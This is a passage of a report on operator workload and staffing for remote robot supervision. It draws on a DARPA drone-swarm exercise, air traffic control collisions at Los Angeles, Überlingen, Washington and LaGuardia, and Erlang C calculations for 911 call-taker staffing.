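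To calculate how often a sensor system raises a false alarm or misses a real overload, researchers need to know when the person was overloaded. In a laboratory they can set the task's difficulty and check the sensors against it. Outside the laboratory they usually have no such reference, so a laboratory error rate may not hold in a working control room.

### One commander and 100 robots

For *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker took workload sensors to the final exercise of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The exercise was held at a US Army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and directed small drones and ground robots through a mock town to find and disable marked targets.

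The commander rarely steered a robot. Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan that assigned robots to tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander started the phases of the plan and ordered further tasks as information came in. The software could choose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route. If a robot stayed blocked, the commander could order it to move a little and try again.

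Adams and colleagues estimated five components of workload:

- For cognitive workload, they used heart rate, its variability, and changes in background noise.
- For physical workload, they used heart rate, breathing rate and posture.
- Speech workload came from the commander's voice: its pitch, loudness and rate, and how much the commander was talking.
- Auditory workload came from a noise meter.
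- Visual workload came from a model, because an eye tracker would not fit under the headset.

Every five seconds, the software combined the five components into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the experimenter also asked the commander to rate each component, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

Of 12,181 usable scores from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1%, or about 31 minutes in all) were in overload and none were in underload. The paper's figure of 3.2% comes from dividing by the normal scores alone. Overload was concentrated in certain periods. On a day when visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of scores were in overload during the first 35 minutes, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift.

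The number of robots explains little of the pattern:

| Shift | Robots available | Commander | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 8 a.m. | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | First | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10 a.m. (visitors) | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | Second | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | Changed repeatedly as the network failed | Second | 6.1% |
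| 18 November, 1:30 p.m. | 140 real, 50 simulated | Both together; only the first wore sensors | 0% |

The same commander was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated robots than with about 90 real ones. Part of this difference may come from the measurements, since the researchers had no speech data on 11 November and used a value from a model instead. But the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, also happened without a large swarm. The radio network had failed, and the second commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. In the debriefing, the first commander described feeling "red lined" when having to pick each robot by hand because the software's choices could not be trusted.

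Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. It comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The paper gives the most detail about the visitors' day, when the total of 103 different robots included simulated ones. The commander also had people on site to swap batteries, watch for danger and set up communications. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same program, which divided its work among five roles. One was a "swarm health engineer" who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots for the kind of trouble that overloaded the lone commander.

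The scores also left out visual workload, although watching robots is largely visual work. In the five shifts where the noise meter worked, it gave good readings for only about 22% of the data points. The thresholds and the trained software came from earlier experiments, including one in which a person supervised a single simulated aircraft. On the visitors' day, the physical score went above 60 while the commander was doing little physical work, apparently because stress had raised the commander's heart and breathing rates. There was no independent record of when the commanders were overloaded, so the rates of false alarms and missed overloads are unknown.

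The spoken ratings couldn't settle the matter either, because none fell within the overload of 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The experimenter had planned to ask at 12:40, when the score was also high, but was distracted and missed that round. The next ratings, at 12:50, gave an overall workload of 30 out of 100. Anyone with only those ratings would have concluded that the shift was going smoothly.

### Ratings that depend on what came before

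In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether a workload rating reflects only the present load. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of moving drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and afterwards participants reported its color and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

One group of 16 people saw clips with between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. They tended to rate the workload higher when the number had just fallen than when it had stayed the same, and the same or lower when it had just risen. The second group, of 18 people, saw changes of 4 to 16 drones. The effect on ratings faded once the change reached eight drones, but at that size people started to become less accurate when the number rose.

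These differences are modest and come from very short clips, and software could detect a missing drone without help. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about any single rating. A remote operator who has just finished a difficult scene may rate the next, easier one too high.

Other researchers want to use the measurements immediately to divide work according to each person's cognitive load. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) describes a test in which pairs of operators watched up to five simulated security cameras each while sensors tracked them. The swarm study shows the risk of relying on heart rate alone, since the system could take work away from someone who is merely nervous.

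### When there is too little to do

The National Academies cautioned in *Flight to the Future* (1997) that research on controllers has to consider the whole range of workload, including the low end. People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them, an effect called vigilance loss. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour.

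A low workload rating doesn't show whether a controller's attention is slipping. In one simulation, controllers reported lower workload when they only monitored a sector than when they controlled it. A manager could take the lower rating as good news, or as a sign that the controllers could watch more aircraft, when they may be paying less attention.

Waiting can also increase a person's perceived workload, even as the sensor score falls. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, the first commander had a sensor score of 52 around 2:10 p.m., while he was issuing orders. Ten minutes later, while he waited for his colleague to launch the next plan, the score had dropped to 36. But his own workload rating rose from 38 to 44, and his stress rating also rose.

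Rudin and colleagues recommend breaks or side tasks to keep staff focused during long shifts in automated-vehicle centers. A side task may keep an operator alert, but the operator has to stop it when a vehicle needs help, so a center would need to check that side tasks don't slow responses.

### Operators who wait for requests

ISA and ATWIT suit controllers because their work is continuous. Traffic changes little from one minute to the next, so a workload rating every minute or two misses little. Both methods suit an operator with assigned robots for the same reason.

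For an operator who serves a queue, the load can jump within seconds. Suppose the operator handles six requests an hour and each takes three minutes. During the first minute, while working out what is happening, the operator would rate the workload 9 out of 10. The next two minutes would get a 5, and the time between requests a 1. The average for the hour is:

(6 × 9 + 12 × 5 + 42 × 1) ÷ 60 = 2.6

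This operator is overloaded at the start of every request, yet the average suggests a quiet job. A workload prompt every two minutes would miss half of those first minutes. If the prompt came every ten minutes, as at Fort Campbell, and requests arrived at random, more than half of all hours would have no rating from a first minute. With a NASA-TLX questionnaire at the end of the shift, the operator would have to summarize both the rushed and idle periods in one set of numbers.

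More frequent prompts would catch more of the peaks in workload but would also interrupt the work at those moments, which matters more when an exchange lasts only seconds. A center could instead ask for one rating right after each request, about its hardest moment, and keep these ratings separate from those for idle time. It would still have to allow for the carry-over that Hunt and colleagues found.

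SPAM's two delays also have counterparts in the records a request system can keep. The time from a request's arrival to the operator's first action shows whether the operator was ready, and the time from that action to the answer shows how long the scene took to understand. A controller who is slow to answer may have lost track of traffic already on the display, whereas an operator working from a queue had no earlier picture to lose. The operator's delay could come from a confusing street, a poor camera view or tiredness, and a fast answer may still be wrong. Replaying old requests with known answers among the real ones would let a center compare operators on the same scene and see whether they slow down or make more mistakes after a long wait.

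Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for automated-vehicle centers, including how quickly staff respond to a stopped vehicle and how many collisions involve remote assistance. None of them measures operator workload, so a center could do well on response time while its staff rush through the first minute of every request.

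## Combining positions under one controller, and the accidents that followed

A capacity limit or workload rating protects a controller only if somebody acts on it in time, usually by changing how many people share the work in the control room. When traffic is light, one controller works two or more positions at once, called combined positions, and the supervisor splits them again when traffic builds up. In four collisions between 1991 and 2026, a controller lost track of one aircraft or gave conflicting clearances while dealing with something else. The official reports give workload a smaller part in these collisions than the phrase "one overloaded controller" suggests.

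### Who combines positions, and who splits them

To combine two positions, one controller takes over the other's radio frequency, displays and aircraft. To split them, a second controller hears a briefing on the traffic and takes over one of the frequencies. Radar centers do the same with sectors, joining neighboring ones at night and separating them before the morning rush. The operations supervisor decides when to combine or split. If there isn't one on the shift, the decision is made by a controller-in-charge, who runs the room and often works a position too.

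Some facilities give the supervisor a lot of discretion. The tower procedures at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport specified hours when a separate controller should normally handle helicopters, but let the supervisor combine that position with local control after considering staffing, weather and traffic. LaGuardia Airport in New York has a stricter rule. *LaGuardia Controller Staffing May Have Violated Procedures Night of Collision, Document Shows* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a 2023 procedures document that bars the tower from going down to one position before midnight, or before 90 minutes into the shift if that is later. Even after that, staff must split the positions again as traffic increases.

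Controllers in the Washington tower disagreed about combining the positions. Some told investigators that it reduced their workload because they no longer had to coordinate with a helicopter controller. Others preferred a split because it gave them another controller watching the traffic and less crowded frequencies. Both views are reasonable, since a split divides the traffic but adds coordination. If one controller takes seven airplanes and another takes five helicopters, 35 of the 66 possible pairs of aircraft contain one of each, and the two controllers have to coordinate on those pairs.

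Splits tend to come late because they take the most attention when controllers have the least to spare. The busy controller has to brief a colleague while still talking to pilots, and the colleague needs time to build a picture of the traffic. Many peaks also pass within a few minutes, so waiting often causes no trouble and controllers learn to do it again. Controllers usually ask for help based on how busy they feel, but in the FAA's simulation of rising traffic, they were already making errors at levels they judged manageable. A split based on a forecast would come early enough, but on many nights the extra controller would seem unnecessary.

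### Los Angeles, 1991

On 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed at Los Angeles on a runway where a SkyWest commuter plane was waiting to take off. The collision and fire killed 35 people. The local controller was responsible for the two northern runways, while colleagues handled the southern runways, the taxiways and departure clearances.

A little over two minutes before the collision, she told the SkyWest crew to line up partway along the runway and wait. She then made several calls to another commuter plane, which had left her frequency. About a minute before the collision, she cleared the 737 to land. After that, the crew of a third commuter plane said they were ready for takeoff. She could not find their flight strip, the slip of paper with the flight's details, because it was still at another position. By then she had lost track of the SkyWest plane.

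The tower's ground radar was out of service that evening, and lights near the terminal made the waiting plane hard to see. Under local procedures, the ground controller also no longer handled flight strips, which saved work but removed a check on where each aircraft was.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, identified management failures as the probable cause. The facility had not provided the redundancy that national standards called for, and the FAA had not supervised it properly. According to the board's report, those failures created the conditions in which the controller lost awareness of the traffic. A lighter workload might have helped her, but the facility would still have lacked those checks the next time a controller forgot a waiting plane.

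### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. A control center in Zurich managed the airspace. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, as was customary when traffic was light. The other was covering two workstations with different frequencies, one for aircraft passing overhead and one for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen.

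Technicians were working on the center's systems that night. The radar ran in a reduced mode without its visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines were off. The controller repeatedly tried to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, but the backup line didn't work.

| Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, gets a conflict warning and starts trying to phone Zurich, without success |
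| 50 seconds | Collision avoidance equipment on both aircraft warns the crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | The onboard equipment tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 seconds | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody reports hearing it |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |

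The Tupolev crew descended on the controller's instruction, while the Boeing crew descended in response to their collision-avoidance equipment. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, assumed the conflict was resolved, and went back to handling the Airbus.

Germany's accident investigation bureau named two immediate causes in its 2004 report. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the onboard command to climb. The report also listed two underlying causes. International rules about the onboard equipment were incomplete and contradictory, and the company's management had tolerated single-controller nights for years. A limit on the number of aircraft would not have helped, because the controller was handling only a few. He had trouble because they were on two screens in different parts of his work area, and a telephone fault took up the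 time he needed for scanning.

### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The fullest account is the analysis section of the NTSB's final report, which Homendy, the board's chair, reproduced for a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

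One controller was working both local control and helicopter control. He talked to airplane pilots on one frequency and helicopter pilots on another. Both groups could hear him, but neither could hear the other.

| Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 minutes | The controller feels "a little overwhelmed"; traffic peaks at five airplanes and five helicopters |
| 7 minutes 31 seconds | One helicopter leaves, and he decides that he can manage |
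| About 5 minutes | The jet's crew calls the tower, and he asks whether they can land on runway 33 instead of runway 1 |
| About 2 minutes | He tells the helicopter about the jet; its instructor pilot reports seeing it and offers to stay clear |
| About 90 seconds | The number of aircraft on his frequencies rises to 12 |
| About 20 seconds | After a conflict alert, he asks whether the helicopter has the jet in sight |
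| 17 seconds | He tells it to pass behind the jet, but a crew member's microphone blocks most of the instruction |
| 0 seconds | He is talking to a different airplane |

In the last two minutes, the controller and his aircraft exchanged 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds. These involved only six of the 12 aircraft he was responsible for. He later told investigators that he had meant to warn the jet's crew about the helicopter too, but other tasks came first. He also said that he would have asked for the combined positions to be split if two more helicopters had arrived.

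The supervisor and four controllers were on duty, enough to split the positions, and the NTSB concluded that staffing had not forced the combination. The supervisor said afterwards that a split had been unnecessary in the previous hour because there was only one helicopter at a time, which doesn't match the traffic count. He had been supervising for over two hours without relief. An assistant controller was supposed to watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the alert sounded.

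The board found that combining the positions had raised the controller's workload and reduced his awareness of the traffic, and that the supervisor should have separated them by then. It was more cautious about what a split would have changed, saying the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory."

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists workload well down its statement of probable cause, after the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A second controller would not have changed the route or corrected the helicopter's altimeter, which would have read about 100 feet too low. Because of that error, the helicopter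 crew probably didn't know they were flying above the route's 200-foot ceiling. They also probably mistook another airplane for the jet.

Splitting the positions between two controllers doesn't guarantee safety either. The NTSB's account of a loss of separation at the same airport in August 2026 lists a helicopter controller and a local controller separately, so each job apparently had its own controller.

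### When most alerts are false alarms

The Washington tower had an automatic conflict alert, which makes a sound, flashes on the radar display, and lists the aircraft involved. Three calculations can set it off, some based on where the aircraft are heading and others on how close they already are. The alert looks and sounds the same in every case, so the controller has to work out how serious it is.

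In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Staff told investigators that it often went off for aircraft on diverging paths, or kept sounding after they had dealt with the problem. The NTSB cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 alerts at 22 facilities. Controllers made no response to 44% of those near airports, and when they did act, they had usually done so before the alert began. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of alerts were a nuisance.

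People who hear many false alarms may become desensitized and respond slowly to a real one. In her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) called this "a concern" at Washington. The evidence that it delayed the controller that night is weak. He finished an exchange with another helicopter and responded about six seconds after the alert started. The bigger problem was that he asked a question, when FAA rules called for an immediate safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if possible, a way out, such as a turn or climb. Asking the question took less thought, and the answer reassured him.

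The NTSB asked the FAA to make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict. A robot operations center also has to choose whether alerts should reflect severity when its software flags vehicles that have stopped or can't determine how to proceed. If a blocked delivery robot and a robotaxi stopped on a railroad crossing trigger the same chime, the operator has to open each case to tell them apart.

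### A tool for deciding when to split

Washington's procedures listed what the supervisor should consider before combining positions, but provided no way to weigh those factors against each other. On the night of the collision, it was dark, helicopter traffic was steady, and arriving airplanes were closer together than the tower had requested, but none of these conditions stood out because all of them were common there.

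The NTSB recommended that the FAA give supervisors a risk assessment tool to use during the shift. It would draw on threat and error management, a method in which staff look for threats such as congestion or bad weather before they lead to mistakes. The board left the design to the FAA and did not set a traffic count or score at which supervisors should split combined positions.

If such a tool had reacted only when the count reached 12, it would have left 90 seconds to find a second controller, brief them and hand over the helicopters. A better time to split the positions was 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, but the tool would have had to keep recommending the split after one helicopter left and the controller felt better. Setting a lower count for combining positions than for splitting them could prevent a brief lull from cancelling the recommendation.

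The board also wants supervisors to log the reason each time they combine another position with local control. Washington's tower had dropped its own logging requirement in June 2024, and investigators couldn't establish why staff had combined the positions on the day of the accident. Such logs would also help measure how much risk combining positions adds. Towers do this routinely, and the four collisions show how it can fail, but nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many hours towers spend with positions combined and how busy those hours are.

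### LaGuardia, 2026

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The truck was in a convoy of seven vehicles responding to an emergency involving another airplane. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:31:42 p.m. | The other airplane's emergency begins near Terminal B |
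| 11:35:07 | The local controller clears the jet to land |
| 11:35:47 | The convoy calls the tower, but another transmission covers the call |
| 11:36:21 | The convoy calls again |
| 11:36:44 | The local controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 11:37:04 | He clears the convoy to cross; the jet is a quarter of a mile out and about 130 feet up |
| 11:37:12 | He gives another airplane a taxi instruction, then tells the truck to stop |
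| 11:37:20 | He repeats the order to stop; the truck is about 100 feet from the runway at 29 mph |
| About 11:37:24 | The jet hits the truck |

The controller gave two clearances for the same runway 117 seconds apart. He recognized the conflict within eight seconds of the second clearance. A firefighter in the truck heard the first call to stop but didn't know who it was for.

Two days after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that at least one controller had been doing several jobs (Michigan Public, 2026) and that investigators had conflicting information about who was handling ground control. Current and retired controllers who listened to the radio recordings told Reuters that the local controller seemed to be handling ground control too. In ABC7 New York's *Staffers may have violated procedure night of deadly LaGuardia plane collision*, a former FAA vice president said he heard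 the same voice clearing the jet and the vehicles.

According to the preliminary report, two controllers were working in the tower. One had local control, and the other had ground control and was also the controller-in-charge. The second controller was busy coordinating the emergency with the airplane, the ramp and the fire crews, so the local controller began transmitting on both frequencies, to runway and taxiway traffic. That is why listeners heard one voice. The NTSB has not determined whether this temporary arrangement broke the rule against going down to one position before midnight.

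LaGuardia's tower adopted the midnight rule after a private jet and a vehicle collided at the airport in 1997 while one controller was working all the tower's positions. A rule about positions can't stop one controller's work from passing to the other when one of them has an emergency to handle, and on a two-person shift there was nobody else to take it.

Traffic was also heavier than usual because weather delays had pushed flights into the late evening. Seventy flights took off or landed between 10 p.m. and the crash, compared with an average of 53 for the same period since 2022. Controllers told Reuters that a tower would typically call in more staff or ask people to stay late on such a night.

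The airport's safety equipment did not prevent the collision. LaGuardia has a surface surveillance system that should warn of runway conflicts, but it gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, and the system could not track them reliably in a tight group. According to FOD News, the FAA had advised airports in May 2025 to fit vehicles with transmitters but did not require it. Red lights at the runway entrance worked and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, but the truck drove past them.

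### The two controllers who left early

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FAA was moving to fire two other LaGuardia controllers. According to AVweb's summary, the agency had determined that they left about an hour before their shifts ended on the night of the crash. CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cites a government source who confirmed the early departures. Khaleej Times' *FAA moves to fire two controllers who left work* (2026) reports that officials told Reuters the two should have been on duty when the crash happened.

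Controllers call leaving before the end of a shift an "early shove", and one told Reuters that it had been common at many facilities for years. Tom Lintner, a former LaGuardia controller, said in NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026) that controllers work traffic for up to two hours and then take a break. When the last break runs to the end of the shift, he explained, a manager can easily justify letting the controller go home when it starts.

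According to the preliminary report, having two controllers was consistent with the tower's basic midnight schedule. If the reports are right, two more people from the earlier shift should have been in the building and could have taken over ground control or the emergency, though it is unclear whether anyone would have called them back from a break. As of 27 August, the NTSB had not issued a probable cause or determined whether their absence, staffing or workload played a role. The findings on its case page, *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026), date from 23 April.

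### Who else could have noticed

| Accident | What took the controller's attention | The safety net | Who else might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | A plane off frequency and a missing flight strip | Ground radar out of service | The ground controller, who no longer handled the strips |
| Überlingen | A late arrival on another screen and a dead telephone line | Visual warning off, audible alert unheard | A colleague who was resting; a controller in Karlsruhe who couldn't get through |
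| Washington | Calls from other airplanes and helicopters | An alert that staff heard often | An assistant taking notes and a supervisor who didn't see the traffic build |
| LaGuardia | Ground traffic during another emergency | No alert from surface radar | The controller-in-charge, who was handling that emergency |

In each case, a second task distracted the controller while a conflict was developing, and the equipment meant to catch the mistake was missing or ineffective. The last column varies more. At Washington, two people in the room had a duty to notice. Assigning a second person to watch is therefore not enough if that person also has paperwork or has watched for too long to stay attentive. At Überlingen, the person who noticed was in another country and had no working line to the person who could act.

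The controller-in-charge at LaGuardia may be the most useful comparison for a robot operations center. A shift lead who answers vehicle requests when the queue grows will stop overseeing the room when it most needs oversight. Similarly, when one person handles both routine requests and collisions, one duty can keep them from the other. Waymo's Event Response Team avoids that combination, provided it has enough people to handle more than one collision at a time.

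### Robot incidents

There is little public evidence that divided attention among remote operators has caused robot accidents. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote agent gave it an incorrect command. This was clearly operator error, but the known facts don't establish whether the agent was busy, distracted or simply misread the scene. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco is even weaker evidence, because it moved before anyone at the operations center had responded.

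An older drone accident is closer to the tower cases. In April 2006, a US border agency's Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze. He switched control to a second console, where a lever that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine. It was in the wrong position and cut off the fuel. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The pilot was flying only one aircraft, so the case shows the danger of combining two jobs at one console but is little help in judging how many robots a person can supervise.

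The lack of cases doesn't show that remote operators cope well, because outsiders can't compare errors with workload without the request counts that the companies withhold. The Washington investigators could reconstruct the controller's last two minutes from radio and radar recordings. To do the same for a remote operator, an investigator would need the time of every request, what was on the operator's screens, which alerts sounded, and what else the operator was handling when the error occurred.

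## Answering-time standards and the number of call-takers they require

In an understaffed control tower, the first sign of the shortage may be a missed conflict. A 911 center can detect a shortage earlier, because callers wait longer and the phone system times every wait. US centers therefore plan staffing around a service level, the share of calls they must answer within a stated time. They can convert that target into a number of call-takers with a formula from 1917. A remote assistance center with a shared queue can use the same formula if it corrects for the ways robots differ from callers.

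### Fifteen seconds and twenty seconds

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), a professional body for 911 staff, set the current targets in 2020. Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards* quotes the clause, which requires a center to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds ("shall") and recommends that it answer 95% within 20 seconds ("should").

Answering time runs from when the call arrives at the center to when the caller and the call-taker can begin to talk. It doesn't include anything that happens afterwards, so a center can meet the answering-time standard and still take several minutes to send an ambulance.

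NENA recommends that centers check their results at least monthly, using a full month of data. A center with 30,000 calls in a month can answer 3,000 of them late and still comply, even if most of the late ones came on four Friday nights. Local authorities may also measure by the week or day, which would show the delays on those nights.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes, has a separate standard for emergency communications. An older version, NFPA 1221, required 95% of calls to be answered within 15 seconds and 99% within 40, according to Firehouse's *Dispatch Times*. The District of Columbia Fire and EMS Department listed the same figures among its objectives. NENA says in *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* that it worked with NFPA to harmonize their standards.

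The two sets of targets probably match now, since Utah's 911 agency cites both NENA and the current NFPA 1225 for the 15- and 20-second limits. But CONFIRE, a California agency that dispatches fire crews and ambulances, takes NFPA 1225 to require 90% of calls to be answered within 10 seconds, while its *911 Call-Processing Workshop* gives NFPA's limit as 15 seconds. Ten seconds was a common target before 2020, and some people in the field may still be quoting it.

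These numbers appear to be conventions that committees have revised and aligned over the years, with little sign that anyone derived them from what happens to callers. NFPA Journal (2023), the association's own magazine, acknowledged that no scientific evidence shows that the standard's specific times are vital for adequate performance. CONFIRE's workshop slides attribute a similar 2020 conclusion to NENA, though NENA may have meant the time spent processing a call after answering it.

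NFPA's research foundation examined 1.2 million call records. NFPA Journal reports that centers following NFPA 1225 took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds to process a call, compared with nearly seven minutes at centers that followed no standard. Fuller, one of the researchers, concluded that centers need time goals. That may be right, but centers that adopt a standard may also have more staff and better software, and the comparison didn't measure survival. Faster answers must help some callers, such as those reporting a cardiac arrest, but that doesn't make 15 seconds a better target than 10 or 25, so a robot company that adopted the 15-second target would be following a convention.

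### From calls per hour to call-takers

Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published the formula now called Erlang C in 1917. It uses these quantities:

- λ is the average number of calls that arrive per second.
- T is the mean handling time in seconds, including any work after the caller hangs up.
- A is the offered load, λ × T, in erlangs. One erlang keeps one person busy all the time.
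- N is the number of call-takers on duty.
- t is the target answering time in seconds.
- C is the probability that a new call finds everyone busy and has to wait.

At any moment, some number of calls, k, is in progress or waiting. If calls arrive at random, the chance of finding exactly k of them is proportional to A^k ÷ k! for as long as somebody is free. (The exclamation mark means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k.) Once everyone is busy, calls end no faster however long the queue gets, so each extra call in the queue is less likely than the one before by a factor of A ÷ N. Adding up all the cases in which everyone is busy gives a quantity W:

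W = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

The probability of waiting is W as a share of all the cases:

C = W ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + A^(N−1) ÷ (N−1)! + W)

While everyone is busy, calls end at a rate of N ÷ T per second and new ones arrive at a rate of A ÷ T. The difference between these rates determines how quickly the remaining waits run out:

Service level = 1 − C × e^(−(N − A) × t ÷ T)

Average wait = C × T ÷ (N − A)

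Here e is the constant 2.718. If N is no larger than A, the queue grows forever and the formula has no answer.

The Los Angeles Police Department's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) gives an average of 332 emergency calls an hour. The department used an Erlang calculator but didn't publish its handling time, so 150 seconds is an assumption here. The load is then 332 × 150 ÷ 3,600, or 13.8 erlangs. With 19 call-takers, C comes to 0.137 and the exponential term to 0.597, so the service level at 15 seconds is 1 − 0.137 × 0.597, or 91.8%. Other staffing levels give:

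| Call-takers | Utilization | Calls that wait | Answered within 15 s | Answered within 20 s | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99% | 95% | 7% | 7% | 14 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 48% | 62% | 64% | 33 s |
| 17 | 81% | 32% | 76% | 79% | 15 s |
| 18 | 77% | 21% | 86% | 88% | 8 s |
| 19 | 73% | 14% | 92% | 93% | 4 s |
| 20 | 69% | 8% | 95% | 96% | 2 s |

Nineteen people meet the 90% requirement, and 20 also meet the 95% recommendation. Fourteen people have just enough hours to handle all the calls, but callers wait an average of 14 minutes because idle time in quiet periods can't be used in busy ones. With 18 people, the average wait is eight seconds, but the center still misses the 90% requirement. CONFIRE makes this argument against relying on averages in its workshop slides.

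In this example, the choice of target affects staffing less than the handling time does. Answering 90% of calls within 10 seconds also takes 19 people, and NFPA's old requirement of 99% within 40 seconds takes 21. If the handling time rises from 150 to 180 seconds, meeting both of NENA's targets takes 23 people. A center that stayed at 20 would answer 75% of calls within 15 seconds, down from 95%.

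Eurocontrol starts from a utilization limit of 70% and works out how many aircraft a sector can take, whereas a call center starts from a waiting time, and its utilization follows from that. The 69% in the last row is close to Eurocontrol's figure only by coincidence, and a center of a different size would have a different percentage.

### Why large pools need fewer spare people

Suppose the same 332 calls went to several separate centers that couldn't help one another, each of which had to meet both NENA targets:

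| Separate centers | Calls per hour at each | Call-takers at each | Call-takers in all | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332 | 20 | 20 | 69% |
| 2 | 166 | 12 | 24 | 58% |
| 4 | 83 | 7 | 28 | 49% |
| 8 | 41.5 | 5 | 40 | 35% |

The workload is 13.8 erlangs in every row. One center needs about six more people than that, and eight centers together need 26 more than that. A rush of calls from one neighborhood often coincides with a lull in another, so the same spare person can cover both if all the calls go to one center. Separate centers must each keep their own spare people for a rush.

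This is also why a fixed number of calls per person is a poor staffing rule. Call-takers in the single center each handle 16.6 calls an hour, while those in the smallest centers handle 8.3, although callers get similar service. In *Next Generation 9-1-1 Staffing*, an article for the public safety communications association APCO, Leese (2016) doubted that anyone would find a standard ratio of call-takers to call volume or population. A fixed number of robots per operator has the same weakness when operators share a queue.

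When the Los Angeles city council asked about assigning some operators only to non-emergency calls, the police department advised against it. Its "secondary" operators normally take non-emergency calls but answer any waiting 911 call first, so limiting them to routine calls would have removed that reserve from the 911 queue. NENA's standard also puts 911 lines first, followed by non-emergency lines and then internal ones.

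Specialization can split a pool of agents even when they all work in one room. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for that type. If every agent holds every certification, the company has one pool. But if a quarter of the agents handle one kind of request and no one else is allowed to, those agents need their own spare capacity, as the smaller centers do in the table.

### Where the formula goes wrong

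Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently. A highway crash breaks this assumption because everyone who drives past may call about it. In a Firehouse column, Barry Furey, who then ran a 911 center in North Carolina, described 15 calls in quick succession about one building explosion. If those calls reached the example's 20-person room while 14 call-takers were busy, the other six would answer six of them at once. A call would then end about every 7.5 seconds, so seven of the nine remaining callers would wait more than 15 seconds. Robots also send correlated requests, for instance when a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district.

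The formula also assumes a steady rate, but the 332 calls an hour in Los Angeles are an average over day and night. The department received 2.95 million 911 calls in 2024, an average of 336 an hour. If the busy half of the day brought 432 calls an hour and the quiet half 232, 20 people on duty throughout would answer only about 55% of calls within 15 seconds in the busy half and about 71% over the whole day, not 95%. A center has to run the calculation separately for each hour or half hour and schedule people to match.

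The formula assumes that no caller hangs up. In Los Angeles, the department answered about 2.40 million of the 2.95 million calls it received in 2024, leaving 19% unanswered, presumably in most cases because the caller gave up. Hang-ups shorten the queue, so callers who stay on the line at a badly understaffed center wait less than the formula predicts. Some of those who hang up will call again, which adds to the load.

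The department's figures for 4 August 2024 show how far actual performance can differ from the formula's prediction. The department assigned 24 people to answer 8,316 emergency calls over 24 hours. Even on 12-hour shifts, that would be 12 people at a time, too few for the 14 erlangs those calls would create at 150 seconds each. The formula predicts that the queue would have grown all day, but the center answered 45% of calls within 15 seconds. Secondary operators were also helping, some callers were probably giving up, and the true handling time may be shorter than 150 seconds.

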